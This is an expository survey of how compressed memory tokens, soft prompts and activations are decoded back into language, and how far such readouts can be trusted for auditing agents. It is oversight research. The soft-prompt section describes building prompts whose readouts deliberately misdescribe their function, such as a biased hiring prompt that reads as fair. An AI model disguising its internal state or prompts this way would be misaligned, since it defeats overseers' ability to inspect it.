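# Translating compressed memory tokens and latent activations back into natural language

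## What compressed memory is and what it means to read it back

Compressed memory is information that a language model stores as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, instead of as the original text. The vectors take up less of the model's input than the text would, and the model can compute with them directly, but people cannot read them. Researchers therefore try to turn these vectors back into ordinary language, usually with a second model, called the decoder, which may be a copy of the first. The resulting text is called a readout, and the model whose vectors are being read is called the target model. How much to trust a readout depends on where the vectors came from, what training rewarded, and what the readout is supposed to describe.

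### How text becomes vectors

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table. At this stage, "refund" has the same embedding in every sentence.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier positions to each vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After a few layers, the vector at "refund" may also encode whose refund it was and how large it was. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, or hidden state. A forty-layer model produces 1,200 activations for a thirty-token note. The model uses the top-layer activation at the last position to compute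 a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

At each layer, the model also computes three vectors for attention from the activation at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys of the earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. The keys and values of past tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) describes how this cache grows with the length of the context, the depth of the model and the number of requests in a batch, until it takes up most of the processor's memory and bandwidth.

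### Soft prompts, gist tokens and memory tokens

The layers of a transformer will process any vector of the right length, even if it is not the embedding of a real word. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) uses this property to adapt a model to a task without changing the model itself. An input of *n* tokens, with *e* numbers in each embedding, is a table of *n* rows and *e* columns. The method adds *p* rows, called a soft prompt, to the top of this table. Training adjusts only those rows until the frozen model gives the right answers on labelled examples of one task. For the largest model in the paper, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 numbers, or 4,096 per vector.

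A soft prompt sits at the input layer, before the user's text, and condenses a set of examples. There is no original wording to compare a readout with, but an overseer can compare the readout with the task or with the model's behaviour.

Gist tokens are compressed from an existing text. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) inserts one or more special tokens after a written prompt, such as an instruction to translate into French. A modified attention mask stops all later tokens from attending to the prompt but lets them attend to the gist tokens, so anything the model needs from the prompt has to pass through the gist tokens. The embedding of a gist token is the same for every prompt, but the keys and values that the model computes at its position in each layer vary with the prompt, and the system saves these. A gist is therefore a small part of the key-value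 cache that spans the model's layers, whereas a soft prompt is a few vectors at the input. Training rewards the right output for the task, not reconstruction of the prompt, so a gist need not preserve a phrase that makes no difference to the output.

"Memory token" is the broader term, for a vector that a model computes from text or experience, stores, and uses later in place of the text. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ElasticMem*, write the input of a model with such a memory as

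X = [E(x₁), …, E(x_T), z₁, …, z_B],

where each E(x) is the embedding of an ordinary token and each z is a memory token. The position is much like that of a soft prompt, but each z comes from a particular passage.

Designers train memory tokens for different purposes. *NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains them so that a decoder can rebuild the original wording, using 15 vectors for each chunk of text. ElasticMem takes hidden states from the end of a stored passage and uses a trained converter to fit them to the model's input. Its training rewards correct answers or actions, which doesn't ensure that an overseer can recover the passage from the tokens.

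ElasticMem keeps the text of each passage next to its vectors, so a reader can see what was available to the model. The text doesn't show how much of the passage reached the model's input, because a trained policy sets how many vectors from each retrieved passage are included, and the number may be zero.

### Latent memory in agents

An agent is a language model that works over many steps, calling tools and responding to the results, and it usually needs memory that outlasts a single input. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies this memory by form. Token-level memory is text or other discrete units that a person can read and edit. Parametric memory is a change to the model's weights or to weights attached to it. Latent memory is held in the model's internal representations, such as cached keys and values, hidden states, or memory tokens.

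Hu and colleagues further divide latent memory by its origin. Some systems *generate* new vectors that summarise a text, such as gist tokens. Others *reuse* the key-value cache unchanged, which preserves all its information, but the cache grows quickly. A third group *transforms* an existing cache by pruning, merging or compressing it. Hu and colleagues warn that generated memory can lose or bias information, that its errors can build up over repeated cycles of reading and writing, and that transformed states are harder to verify than reused ones. A decoder can therefore describe a vector perfectly and still omit an important fact, because the vector had already lost it.

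The main argument for latent memory is efficiency. An agent with text memory has to put each retrieved note back into its input, where irrelevant notes also take up room, as Feng and colleagues point out. Longer inputs require more computation before the first word of an answer appears. A latent memory replaces *n* tokens with a much smaller number of vectors, *L*, and Zhang and colleagues list the shorter sequence and lower delay as its advantages.

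Suppose an agent that looks after a firm's accounts makes a note: "The client approved a refund of 4,200 dollars on 3 May and asked us not to phone before the audit." The memory system converts the note into five memory tokens, each a vector, and discards the text. If the vectors are as long as those in Lester and colleagues' largest model, they hold 20,480 numbers in total, which is far more data than the twenty-word sentence. "Compressed" refers to positions in the input, and the saving comes from using five of them instead of about two dozen.

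While the note was text, a supervisor could search for it, correct the amount, delete it when the client left, or point to it when someone asked why the agent had not called on 4 May. Hu and colleagues list these abilities to inspect, audit and revise a memory, and to trace a decision to a particular entry, as the strengths of token-level memory. The supervisor can do none of this unaided with the five vectors. Gou observes that it is hard to tell which facts or constraints a latent state preserves, or where information was lost when an output is wrong. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) add in *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* that it is hard to explain why a latent memory system retrieved one piece of evidence and not another.

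Unreadable memory is a different problem from hidden memory, which commercial products may already have. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) distinguishes the stored facts that an agent shows its user from an internal store that the user may not see. If the hidden store holds text, an employee with the right permissions can read it. The same employee could open a memory stored as five vectors but couldn't read it without first translating the vectors into language.

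Hu and colleagues count this low readability as an advantage of latent memory because it protects sensitive information. But it also makes the memory hard to audit, and a decoder good enough for an auditor would work equally well for an intruder who had copied the vectors. Even a good decoder would not give the auditor everything. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an audit as working out which records justified a given action, and that requires the system to have logged the connection between the records and the action at the time.

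### What people ask of a readout

The simplest goal is to recover the source text. For the refund note, the ideal readout is the original sentence, word for word, and anyone who still has the original can score the readout against it. Without the original, a reader can't tell from a fluent readout whether the refund amount is correct.

A request for a description is looser. "A payment to a client, with a restriction on contact" would be a fair description of the five memory tokens, and so would a much longer one. A description can omit things without being false, so the memory may contain information about the audit even if the description doesn't mention it. Descriptions and questions are the only options when no source text ever existed, as with soft prompts.

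The third request is for the answer to a specific question, such as "How large was the refund?" The user decides what matters, which is efficient if the user knows what to ask. But the question also gives the decoder part of the answer. If the user asks "How large was the fine?", the decoder may well give an amount even though the note mentions no fine.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the term "activation verbalisers" for a growing family of methods that put activations into words. An activation oracle takes free-form questions, while a natural language autoencoder writes a description from which a partner model tries to rebuild the activation. Both were developed for activations taken from a running model, and most experiments on faithfulness have also used activations. A stored memory token is also a vector, but it comes from a different training process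 and serves a different purpose, so results about activations are indirect evidence about an agent's memory.

### Claims about the input, the state and the process

A readout is faithful when it is true of what it describes, not merely plausible. Much of the confusion about whether decoders "work" comes from not specifying what the readout is meant to describe. In the refund example, it could describe three things.

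"The note gave the refund as 4,200 dollars" is an input claim, a statement about the source text. It is faithful if the text supports it, whether or not the client really approved the refund. If the agent misheard and wrote down the wrong amount, a faithful readout repeats the wrong amount.

Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says false details about the context are easy to catch because a researcher can check them against the original text. But if an agent has stored a note as five vectors and discarded the text, even claims about the input are no longer easy to check.

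"These memory tokens encode the date of approval" is a state claim, meaning a claim about what the vectors contain. To meet the standard here, a readout must be right about the vectors and must also have got its content from them. As a test, if the note had said 5 June, the vectors should have differed, and the readout should have changed with them. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, similarly defines faithfulness as each claim being true of the activation and grounded in it. The definition expressly excludes whether the explanation describes what the model goes on to compute.

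An input claim can be false when the corresponding state claim is true, and vice versa. Suppose the note says 4,200 dollars, but the compression step garbled the amount and the vectors now encode 4,800. A readout of "4,800" is then false of the note but true of the memory, and it is more useful than the correct amount to a supervisor who wants to know what the agent is about to pay out. Now suppose the vectors lost the amount altogether, and the decoder took "4,200" from other text from the same account. The input claim is correct, but the readout reveals nothing about the memory. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises this concern about existing tests of activation readouts, which a decoder may be able to pass using the input text alone.

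"The agent is not phoning because of the audit" is a process claim, a statement about what the model computes, plans or intends. It is faithful only if the computation works that way. The five vectors might encode the client's request perfectly while the agent fails to call for an unrelated reason, such as having no telephone tool. Establishing a process claim generally takes an intervention, which here would mean changing only the part of the memory that concerns the phone call and seeing whether the agent now calls. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats this kind of check as the standard for interpretability, and argues that a sentence can identify an internal state without saying anything true about what the state does.

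Readouts do not come with these labels. A decoder given the five memory tokens might produce "refund of 4,200 dollars approved, avoiding phone contact until after the audit". The second half could be a paraphrase of the client's request or a report of the agent's present plan. A supervisor who mistakes a paraphrase of the request for the agent's plan may leave the agent unmonitored and miss a phone call it makes before the audit.

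## Recovering the source text from memory tokens

A decoder's ability to recover the source text depends largely on the training objective. Most of the experiments below tested gist tokens or stored memory tokens. The exception is LatentRAG, which decodes activations from a running search agent.

### What training rewards

Mu and colleagues trained gist tokens on task output alone, so two prompts that lead to the same outputs can share a gist. No decoder could then tell which one the user wrote. The method does work well for preserving task output. One gist token replaced handwritten prompts that averaged 26 tokens, and human judges preferred the compressed LLaMA-7B model's answers to an uncompressed model's in 52.3% of comparisons.

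An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses an input and one that rebuilds it. *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to text that a language model would otherwise have to read in full. The encoder in this system, ICAE, is that language model plus an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. It reads the text followed by a row of special tokens, and its outputs at the special tokens' positions become the memory tokens. The decoder is the same language model with its original weights unchanged, so the encoder has to produce vectors that this model can already interpret. *Dodo* (2023), which used ICAE as a baseline, reports that ICAE has 128 memory tokens.

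*When Less is More* (2026) calls this arrangement the prevalent one in context compression, and writes the decoder's task as

P(x | Z) = ∏ P(x_t | x_<t, Z),

where Z stands for the memory tokens and x_<t for the words before position t. The decoder has two sources for each word: the memory, and the text it has already written. After "a refund of 4,200", almost any language model will guess "dollars" without help from the memory. It can't guess the 4,200 that way.

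*Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* (2025) sets three possible losses side by side. For a context C compressed into M, they are

- rebuilding the text: −log P(C | M)
- continuing it with the text C′ that follows: −log P(C′ | M)
- answering a question Q about it with A: −log P(A | M, Q).

Each loss is small when the model gives the right words a high probability. The rebuilding loss covers every word of the refund note, regardless of importance, so "a" is included as well as "not". The question-answering loss favours the details that the training questions tend to cover, which might include the amount but never the phone call.

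### What gist tokens keep and lose

Gist tokens retain some of the source text even when they are trained without a reconstruction loss. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, trained language models to process long documents in segments and keep only gist tokens from earlier segments. In their best design, each gist token covers a short stretch of text. They trained a separate decoder to recover each stretch from its gist token. When each gist token replaced four ordinary tokens, a decoder with eight billion parameters recovered 77.3% of the ordinary tokens. It recovered 39.9% at eight to one and 10.0% at 32 to one.

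A much weaker decoder with a single transformer layer recovered 53.9% at four-to-one compression. Poor recovery may therefore reflect a weak decoder rather than missing information in the memory tokens. Some of a large decoder's advantage may also come from better guesses, because it has learned more about English, but this effect is harder to measure.

How much the losses matter depends on the task. With four-to-one compression, the model answered questions from retrieved documents almost as accurately as with the full text (60.6 against 61.8). On synthetic recall, which requires repeating a planted detail exactly, the score fell from 93.9 to 40.6. It fell to 11.9 at 32 to one. Deng and colleagues trace the losses to three patterns.

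In one failure pattern, called "lost by the boundary", the model's predictions are worse at the start of a new segment than later in it. At the start, the model has only gists of what came before, while later it also has some uncompressed text to work from.

"Lost if surprise" is more worrying for oversight. Deng and colleagues planted a sentence in documents that were mostly about one subject. The sentence gave the favourite food or number of either that subject or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At 4:1 compression, recall showed no real difference between the two. At 8:1, the model recalled the food or number in 50.7% of cases when it concerned the main subject and 35.8% when it concerned Mr. Tree. A request not to phone is the same kind of unexpected detail in a long file about invoices.

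The last pattern, "lost along the way", affects long exact strings. When the model had to repeat a 32-digit identifier, its accuracy over all 32 digits was less than half its accuracy over the first four. The model would be more likely to get a bank account number wrong than a four-digit refund amount.

Adding a reconstruction loss to gist training can improve recall. Training with a small decoder that had to rebuild each stretch of text raised the recall score from 40.6 to 62.0 at 4:1 compression. At 16:1, the score rose only from 13.8 to 14.7, so the extra loss did little once the vectors had too much text to encode.

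### How NextMem learns to return the text

Zhang and colleagues, who released NextMem in March 2026, argue that an agent should store facts losslessly but can store preferences or experience as extracts.

The encoder and decoder are the same language model, Qwen3-8B, with two different adapters. To encode a passage, the system adds a marker to the end of the text, runs the encoder, and takes the top-layer activation at the last position as the first memory token. It appends this vector to the input and runs the encoder again to get the next one, repeating until it has fifteen. Each vector can therefore depend on the ones before it. To decode, the system gives the decoder the fifteen vectors and the marker, and the decoder generates text one token at a time.

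Zhang and colleagues first train the decoder without memory tokens. It receives a passage, the marker, and the passage again, and learns to copy. They then freeze the decoder and train the encoder in fifteen steps. In the first step, one vector replaces the first sixteen tokens of the passage and the rest stays as text. The loss covers only the sixteen replaced tokens, so the encoder improves by storing them in the vector. In the second step, two vectors replace the first 32 tokens, and by the last step, fifteen vectors replace 240. Because the decoder is frozen, the encoder has to produce vectors that a model trained to copy text can copy from.

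Replacing the blocks gradually improves recovery. On RACE, a set of English exam texts, the full method scored 0.86 on a measure of word overlap where 1 is perfect. The score dropped to 0.74 when training replaced all the blocks at once, and to 0.02 without the replacement stage.

To save space, one abandoned version approximated each vector with entries from fixed codebooks. The vectors at all positions became nearly identical, and the decoder's output mostly reflected memorised training data. Someone without the source text could easily have mistaken that output for the contents of the memory.

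The final version does better on this point. Zhang and colleagues took an eight-sentence paragraph, changed the names and objects in one sentence after another, and measured how far each vector moved. Early vectors moved when early sentences changed, and likewise for late ones. A state claim needs this kind of link between text and vector, but they did not test whether the readout changed with the vectors.

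### What a reconstruction score can hide

To test reconstruction, Zhang and colleagues encoded passages from five datasets, decoded them, and compared the results with the originals. One of their scores, F1, counts shared words. If the original has *n* words, the readout has *m*, and they have *s* in common, then

F1 = 2s / (n + m).

NextMem scored higher than ICAE on HotpotQA (0.98 against 0.79), RACE (0.86 against 0.61) and LongMemEval (0.94 against 0.70), which consists of conversations between users and an assistant. The HotpotQA texts were individual supporting sentences, which helps explain the near-perfect score. ICAE ran on Mistral-7B with 128 memory tokens and NextMem on Qwen3-8B with 15, so part of NextMem's lead may come from its base model.

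The refund note has twenty words. If the readout wrongly gives the amount as 4,800 dollars, the other nineteen words match and F1 is 0.95. If the readout instead drops "not", its nineteen words are all correct and F1 is 0.97, although it now contains a request to phone the client before the audit. With both errors, F1 is 0.92, which is higher than NextMem's average on RACE.

Scores meant to compare meaning can be just as misleading. BERTScore measures similarity using a language model's embeddings. On HotpotQA texts, DyPRAG, a baseline that stores passages as small changes to a model's weights, had a BERTScore of 0.80 but an F1 of 0.03.

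Zhang and colleagues also publish decoded passages from a test paragraph about an invented woman called Alice. At 91 words, the readout omitted one word, "recently". At 190 words, close to the length used in training, it changed her city from Los Angeles to San Francisco, her instrument from the violin to the electric bass, her language from Japanese to Spanish, and her adopted pet from a cat to a rabbit. At 263 words, the original ended with Alice's severe peanut allergy, but the readout ended with "She has no dietary restrictions."

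A single invented paragraph is not enough to estimate an error rate, but the false sentences in the readout are as fluent as the true ones, and nothing marks them as guesses. In the larger test, every system's accuracy fell as texts got longer, though NextMem's fell more slowly than the others'. NextMem also did slightly worse on very short texts, possibly because of hallucination.

Zhang and colleagues found similar mistakes when they added random noise to the vectors to simulate imprecise storage. At a noise level of 0.4, the readout was almost identical to the original. At 0.8, where the average scores were still stable, Los Angeles again became San Francisco. At 1.2 the text began to repeat itself and broke off, and at 1.6 one readout opened with an invented date and changed Alice into a man. The preceding sentence says that Alice works in Silicon Valley, so the decoder may have repeatedly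 chosen San Francisco as the most likely city to fill a gap in the memory. Such errors are hard to spot because they fit the rest of the text.

Some reconstruction scores also describe an easier task than the one an overseer faces. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a BLEU score of 99.3 out of 100 for its own system at fourfold compression, and 98.5 for ICAE. BLEU counts short runs of words that two texts share. In a separate test, the decoder had to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. The paper's system then scored 58.2 on 100-token inputs and 37.7 on 500-token inputs, while ICAE scored 29.5 and 9.0. Li and colleagues explain that a decoder always given the correct earlier words during training never learns to recover from its own errors. An overseer without the source text can't supply those words, so the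 lower scores are the relevant ones.

### What a decoder can recover and what the agent can use

Even a perfect reconstruction would not show what information the agent could use when it acted. To test this directly, Zhang and colleagues encoded the passages that contained the answer to each question. The model then answered from either the memory tokens or the text the decoder recovered from them, and another language model judged the answers. The table gives the share of correct answers in each case, and for a model that read the original text.

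| Dataset | NextMem, from vectors | NextMem, from decoded text | ICAE, from vectors | ICAE, from decoded text | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| SQuAD | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| LoCoMo | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| LongMemEval | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

With NextMem, the decoded text was far more useful than the vectors it came from. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the difference is over 43 percentage points. This means that for at least 43 of every 100 questions, the decoded text led to the right answer and the vectors did not. The number is higher if there were also questions where only the vectors worked.

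The vectors contained the information, since the decoder had nothing else from the passage to work with, but the model answering the questions couldn't extract it. Zhang and colleagues say that NextMem's vectors are less optimised for direct use, and see a trade-off between accurate reconstruction and the ability to follow instructions. This fits the training, in which the encoder learned to produce vectors for a decoder that could only copy text, and was not rewarded for vectors that help a model answer questions. The direct scores may also overstate how much the model got from the vectors. The comparison has no model that answered without any passage, so some of the 0.52 on HotpotQA could come from general knowledge.

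Suppose the accounts agent phones the client on 4 May. An investigator decodes the agent's memory, reads "asked us not to phone before the audit", and concludes that the agent knew of the request and ignored it. If the memory works like NextMem's, there is a good chance that the agent never managed to extract the request from the vectors. In that case, the agent would need a better memory system, and retraining it to obey its clients would not fix the fault. The decoded text is good evidence of what the note said, and it is also evidence that the vectors still encode the request in a form that one particular decoder can read. It does not show that the agent could read the request, which can only be established by testing the agent on the vectors.

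ICAE shows a smaller gap in the other direction. The model answered about three more questions per hundred from the vectors than from the decoded text on HotpotQA, and about seven more on SQuAD, but did nearly as well from either on the two sets of long conversations. Where the vectors give better results, the agent can use details that the decoder garbles or leaves out, so the investigator can't conclude that the agent was unaware of the audit just because the decoded memory doesn't mention it.

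The system could avoid this problem by making the agent decode its memory first and then work from the text. The supervisor and the agent would then read the same words, including any errors, provided that the system saves the text when it is decoded. NextMem's decoder samples its words, so decoding the memory again later may produce different text. Working from the decoded text is also the more accurate way to use NextMem, but it puts the full passage back into the agent's input, which latent memory was meant to avoid.

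The vectors also take up more storage than the text. Even NextMem's compact version uses about 30 kilobytes, compared with about one kilobyte for the text. The vectors can also serve as a search index, but a dedicated embedding model worked better. On HotpotQA, it placed a relevant passage among the top five results for 96% of questions, compared with 72% for NextMem. Designers who plan to decode every memory before use would usually do better to keep the text.

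### Memories with no single text behind them

ICAE and NextMem both encode one passage as one set of vectors, so the decoder has one correct output, the original passage. Other designs tie the vectors less closely to a single passage.

In Li and colleagues' system, the compressor writes a sequence of learned codes, called Z-tokens, much as a language model writes words. It draws them from a vocabulary of about 8,000. Li and colleagues found that these codes don't match text one-to-one. The same code can produce different text in different contexts, and the same sentence can receive several valid code sequences when the compressor samples at different settings. Two sentences with similar meanings but hardly any words in common, one about a government's economic reforms in a financial crisis and the other about officials restructuring finances in a debt emergency, shared some codes.

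Li and colleagues compared the passages in which each code occurred and found an average similarity of 0.75, so the reuse isn't random. They interpret the codes as reusable units of meaning, which the decoder narrows down using the neighbouring codes and the text it has already written. An auditor therefore can't interpret a code in isolation, and a change in the stored codes doesn't prove that anyone changed the content. A decoder might also return "debt emergency" where the source has "financial crisis", which is harmless in a summary but could be serious in a contract.

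The compressor varies the number of codes it uses for each stretch of text, which fixed-length gists can't do. It tends to use more codes for stretches that are hard for a language model to predict (a correlation of 0.54 on Wikipedia), which may help with unexpected details.

*MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) computes memory tokens only when a query arrives. It stores one embedding for each document or conversation. A trained module compares the query with the whole store and computes sixteen memory tokens, which go into the input of an unmodified language model. The same store would produce different tokens for "What do we owe this client?" and "Should I phone this client today?" An accurate readout of the tokens for the first question could therefore omit the request not to phone.

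An auditor would therefore need to keep the query, the state of the store at that moment, and preferably the sixteen memory tokens themselves. Decoding the store alone is not enough, because the agent never sees it directly. The module also doesn't produce a list of retrieved documents, because it draws on all the documents at once. In a text-based adventure game, Fallahpour and colleagues had an agent add each turn to its store and compute eight new memory tokens before the next turn. A fifty-turn game could produce dozens of different sets of tokens to audit.

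Memorilla's training doesn't aim at exact wording either. In the first stage, the language model has to paraphrase a Wikipedia passage from the memory tokens, and later stages reward correct answers and summaries. This seems to favour the gist of a story over its details. On questions about books and film scripts, Memorilla beat a system that retrieved fifty text passages by 4.9 points on "why" questions and 7.0 on "how" questions, but lost by 3.5 points on "who" and 2.9 on "which". A supervisor checking a refund would mostly ask "who", "which" and "how much". Fallahpour and colleagues acknowledge that the system can lose fine-grained facts, and suggest combining it with text retrieval.

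### Decoding an agent's thoughts and searches

*LatentRAG* (Zheng and Worring, 2026) applies decoding to the intermediate steps of an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Such agents usually write out a thought and a search query at each step, which is slow. LatentRAG replaces the thought with four vectors and the query with sixteen. These vectors are top-layer activations at special placeholder tokens, and the search engine uses the query vectors directly.

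To make these steps readable, Zheng and Worring also train the language model to turn the vectors back into words. This decoding is optional. LatentRAG took 0.59 seconds per question without it and 1.97 seconds with it, compared with 5.37 seconds for Search-R1, an agent that writes everything out. Each decoding depends only on its own vectors, so an operator could save the vectors and decode only the cases that need review. Training with the decoding loss also raised the share of exactly correct answers from 40.6% to 43.5%.

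The target text for this training comes from another agent, such as Search-R1, that worked through the same questions in ordinary language. Training rewards the decoder for matching what that agent wrote at each point, even when the sentence sounds like a report of LatentRAG's own reasoning, such as "I found out that the place of birth of Vincent Novello is London." Training doesn't check the decoded text against LatentRAG's computation, and LatentRAG writes its final answer without reading that text.

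The decoded thought and the agent's answer can disagree. For a question about who led the British inquiry into the Iraq war, the retrieved document had the name Sir John Chilcot, but the decoded thought read "the Iraq War was led by Sir John Chilworth", and the agent answered "Sir John Chilcott". In another case, Montmorency, the dog in *Three Men in a Boat*, became "Montmorencie" in the thought and "Montmoreiras" in the answer. A supervisor who read only the decoded thought would get the wrong name and would also mispredict the agent's answer. Zheng and Worring suggest that latent vectors may be better suited to abstract concepts than to exact wording.

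Decoded queries have a similar weakness, because a reviewer who typed one into an ordinary search engine could get different documents from the ones the agent saw. For a question about the film *The Beginning or the End*, Search-R1 searched for the title and got an irrelevant book. LatentRAG's query decoded to the same title, with one letter capitalised differently, and its search found the film. Training had also adjusted LatentRAG's search engine, so the better result may not be due entirely to the vectors. Across the test questions, LatentRAG retrieved only 59% of the documents that Search-R1 did.

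## Describing soft prompts by patching and by trained translation

Unlike most memory tokens, a soft prompt does not come from a passage that a decoder can try to restore, so a readout can only describe what the soft prompt makes the model do. That description can name the right task and still be wrong about how the vectors make the model perform it. Most of the experiments below tested soft prompts, although several used patching, which researchers first developed for activations.

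### Nearest words

The simplest way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding is closest to it, so a prompt of fourteen vectors becomes a string of fourteen words. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) treats the word with the highest dot product as the closest. The dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Lester and colleagues had already tried replacing vectors with words, and found that single words were often related to the task but that the whole string made little sense.

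Khashabi and colleagues showed that the string can also be flatly wrong. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = task loss + 0.01 × distance to a chosen text.

The distance is measured between the soft prompt and the embeddings of a text chosen in advance. The 62 texts used were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the nearest words matched the chosen text almost perfectly (an F1 of at least 0.94), while accuracy fell by 2% or less. With one soft prompt, the model sorted news articles by topic with 89% accuracy, although the prompt's nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. With another, whose nearest words were a line of computer code, the model graded film reviews about as well as it did with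 an unconstrained soft prompt.

This is possible because many different vectors have the same nearest word. The vocabulary divides the space of possible vectors into regions, one per word, and a vector can move a long way inside its region without changing the readout. The layers above can turn even small movements into large differences in behaviour. In these experiments, training started from the embeddings of the chosen text, so whatever made the soft prompt work lay in its displacement from those embeddings, which is lost when each vector is rounded to the nearest word. The effect was stronger in larger models. The constraint reduced accuracy on film reviews by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2% in the largest.

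Khashabi and colleagues deliberately built these soft prompts to have misleading nearest words, so the results don't show how often ordinary ones do. But soft prompts pushed towards a correct description of their task did no better than those pushed towards irrelevant text, which suggests that the nearest words have little to do with how well a soft prompt works. Deliberately misleading soft prompts are also the ones an overseer should worry about. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company selling a soft prompt for ranking job applicants that disadvantages a minority group, even though its nearest words describe a fair ranking by merit.

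### Patching a vector into another prompt

Patching uses a model's own layers to interpret a vector, instead of looking it up in a list of words. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general method, and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) describes a version developed at about the same time. Both papers report tests on activations.

The method needs two runs. In the first, the target model reads the source text, and the researcher copies the activation at one position and one layer, called the source layer. In the second, a decoder, which is often the same model, reads a different text called the carrier prompt. The carrier prompt contains a placeholder such as "x" and invites a description of it. When the second run reaches a chosen layer, the researcher overwrites the activation at the placeholder with the copied one. The remaining layers then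 run as usual, and the decoder continues the text. The layer that receives the vector is called the target layer, although it belongs to the decoder's run and not to the target model's. In symbols, the patch is

h̄(ℓ\*, i\*) ← f(h(ℓ, i)),

where ℓ and i are the source layer and position, and ℓ\* and i\* are the layer and position in the carrier run. The function f usually leaves the vector unchanged. If the decoder is a different model, f can be a trained conversion between the two.

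Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" through Vicuna 13B, a chat model, and copied the activation at the last token of "Wales". They patched it into a carrier prompt that listed three names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung) and ended with "x", so the natural continuation was a description of whatever "x" stood for. They used the same layer in both runs and repeated the patch for one layer after another.

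| Layer | What the decoder wrote, shortened |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | a country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | a country in Europe |
| 4 | a title of female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | a title of the wife of the Prince of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles, with her dates and what made her famous |

In the first layers the vector seems to encode only Wales, and by the sixth it encodes the whole phrase. The decoder had no access to the source text, so "Diana" must have come through the vector. Her dates aren't in the source text, so the decoder may have added them from its training.

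The same experiment shows why the choice of layer matters. For "Paris Hilton", the readouts at layers 5 and 6 described a socialite and television personality, but from layer 7 they described a placeholder for a variable. A patch at layer 7 comes after the first six layers have processed the letter "x" at that position, and the decoder can still attend to those traces as it writes. Source layers near the top have a different problem, because activations there increasingly encode the next word instead of the subject.

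A different carrier prompt can elicit a particular fact. If the prompt is "The largest city in x" and the activation for "United States" is patched in at x, the decoder should answer New York. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested twelve kinds of factual and common-sense knowledge, and patching beat a trained classifier on six. They counted a case as correct if patching into any target layer produced the right answer within twenty tokens. This is a fair test of whether the information can be extracted, but a user who doesn't know the answer would have a different readout for each layer and no way to tell which one is correct.

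In SelfIE, the carrier prompt is a request. The user's message consists of five placeholders, all overwritten with the same activation at layer 3, and the reply begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". Chen and colleagues noticed that the decoder often kept writing after it had used up what was in the vector. If the readout is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may have encoded only the mountain. They therefore scored each word by

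P(word | carrier prompt, earlier words, vector) − P(word | carrier prompt, earlier words).

"Everest" should score high because nothing else in the carrier prompt suggests it. "Attraction" should score low because it is likely after "popular tourist" with or without the vector. A high score means that the vector made a word more likely, but the word can still be wrong.

Chen and colleagues also had the decoder choose between two possible states of an object in a text-based game, such as open or closed. It was right in 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the source layer, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy matched that of a classifier trained on 100 examples.

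### Patching soft prompts

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces InSPEcT, which applies patching to soft prompts. The method runs the soft prompt through the model, copies the activations at all of its positions from one layer, and patches them into an equal number of placeholders in a carrier prompt. The carrier prompt lists a few other classification tasks with their labels, such as sorting emails into spam and not spam. If the model processes the soft prompt as a task, it should continue the list with a description of that task.

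At its best, InSPEcT produces readouts such as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The readouts included more of the correct labels when the soft prompt performed better and when it had more vectors. They could also point to a fault. On a task with five grades of film review, many readouts listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". With those soft prompts, the model had trouble with the extremes and labelled half of the "terrible" reviews as "bad".

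The main weakness is sensitivity to the pair of layers. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found that most of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave nonsense. Trying every pair took about 25 minutes per task. The larger obstacle is that they picked the best pair by comparing its readouts with the correct description, which an overseer with an unknown soft prompt doesn't have.

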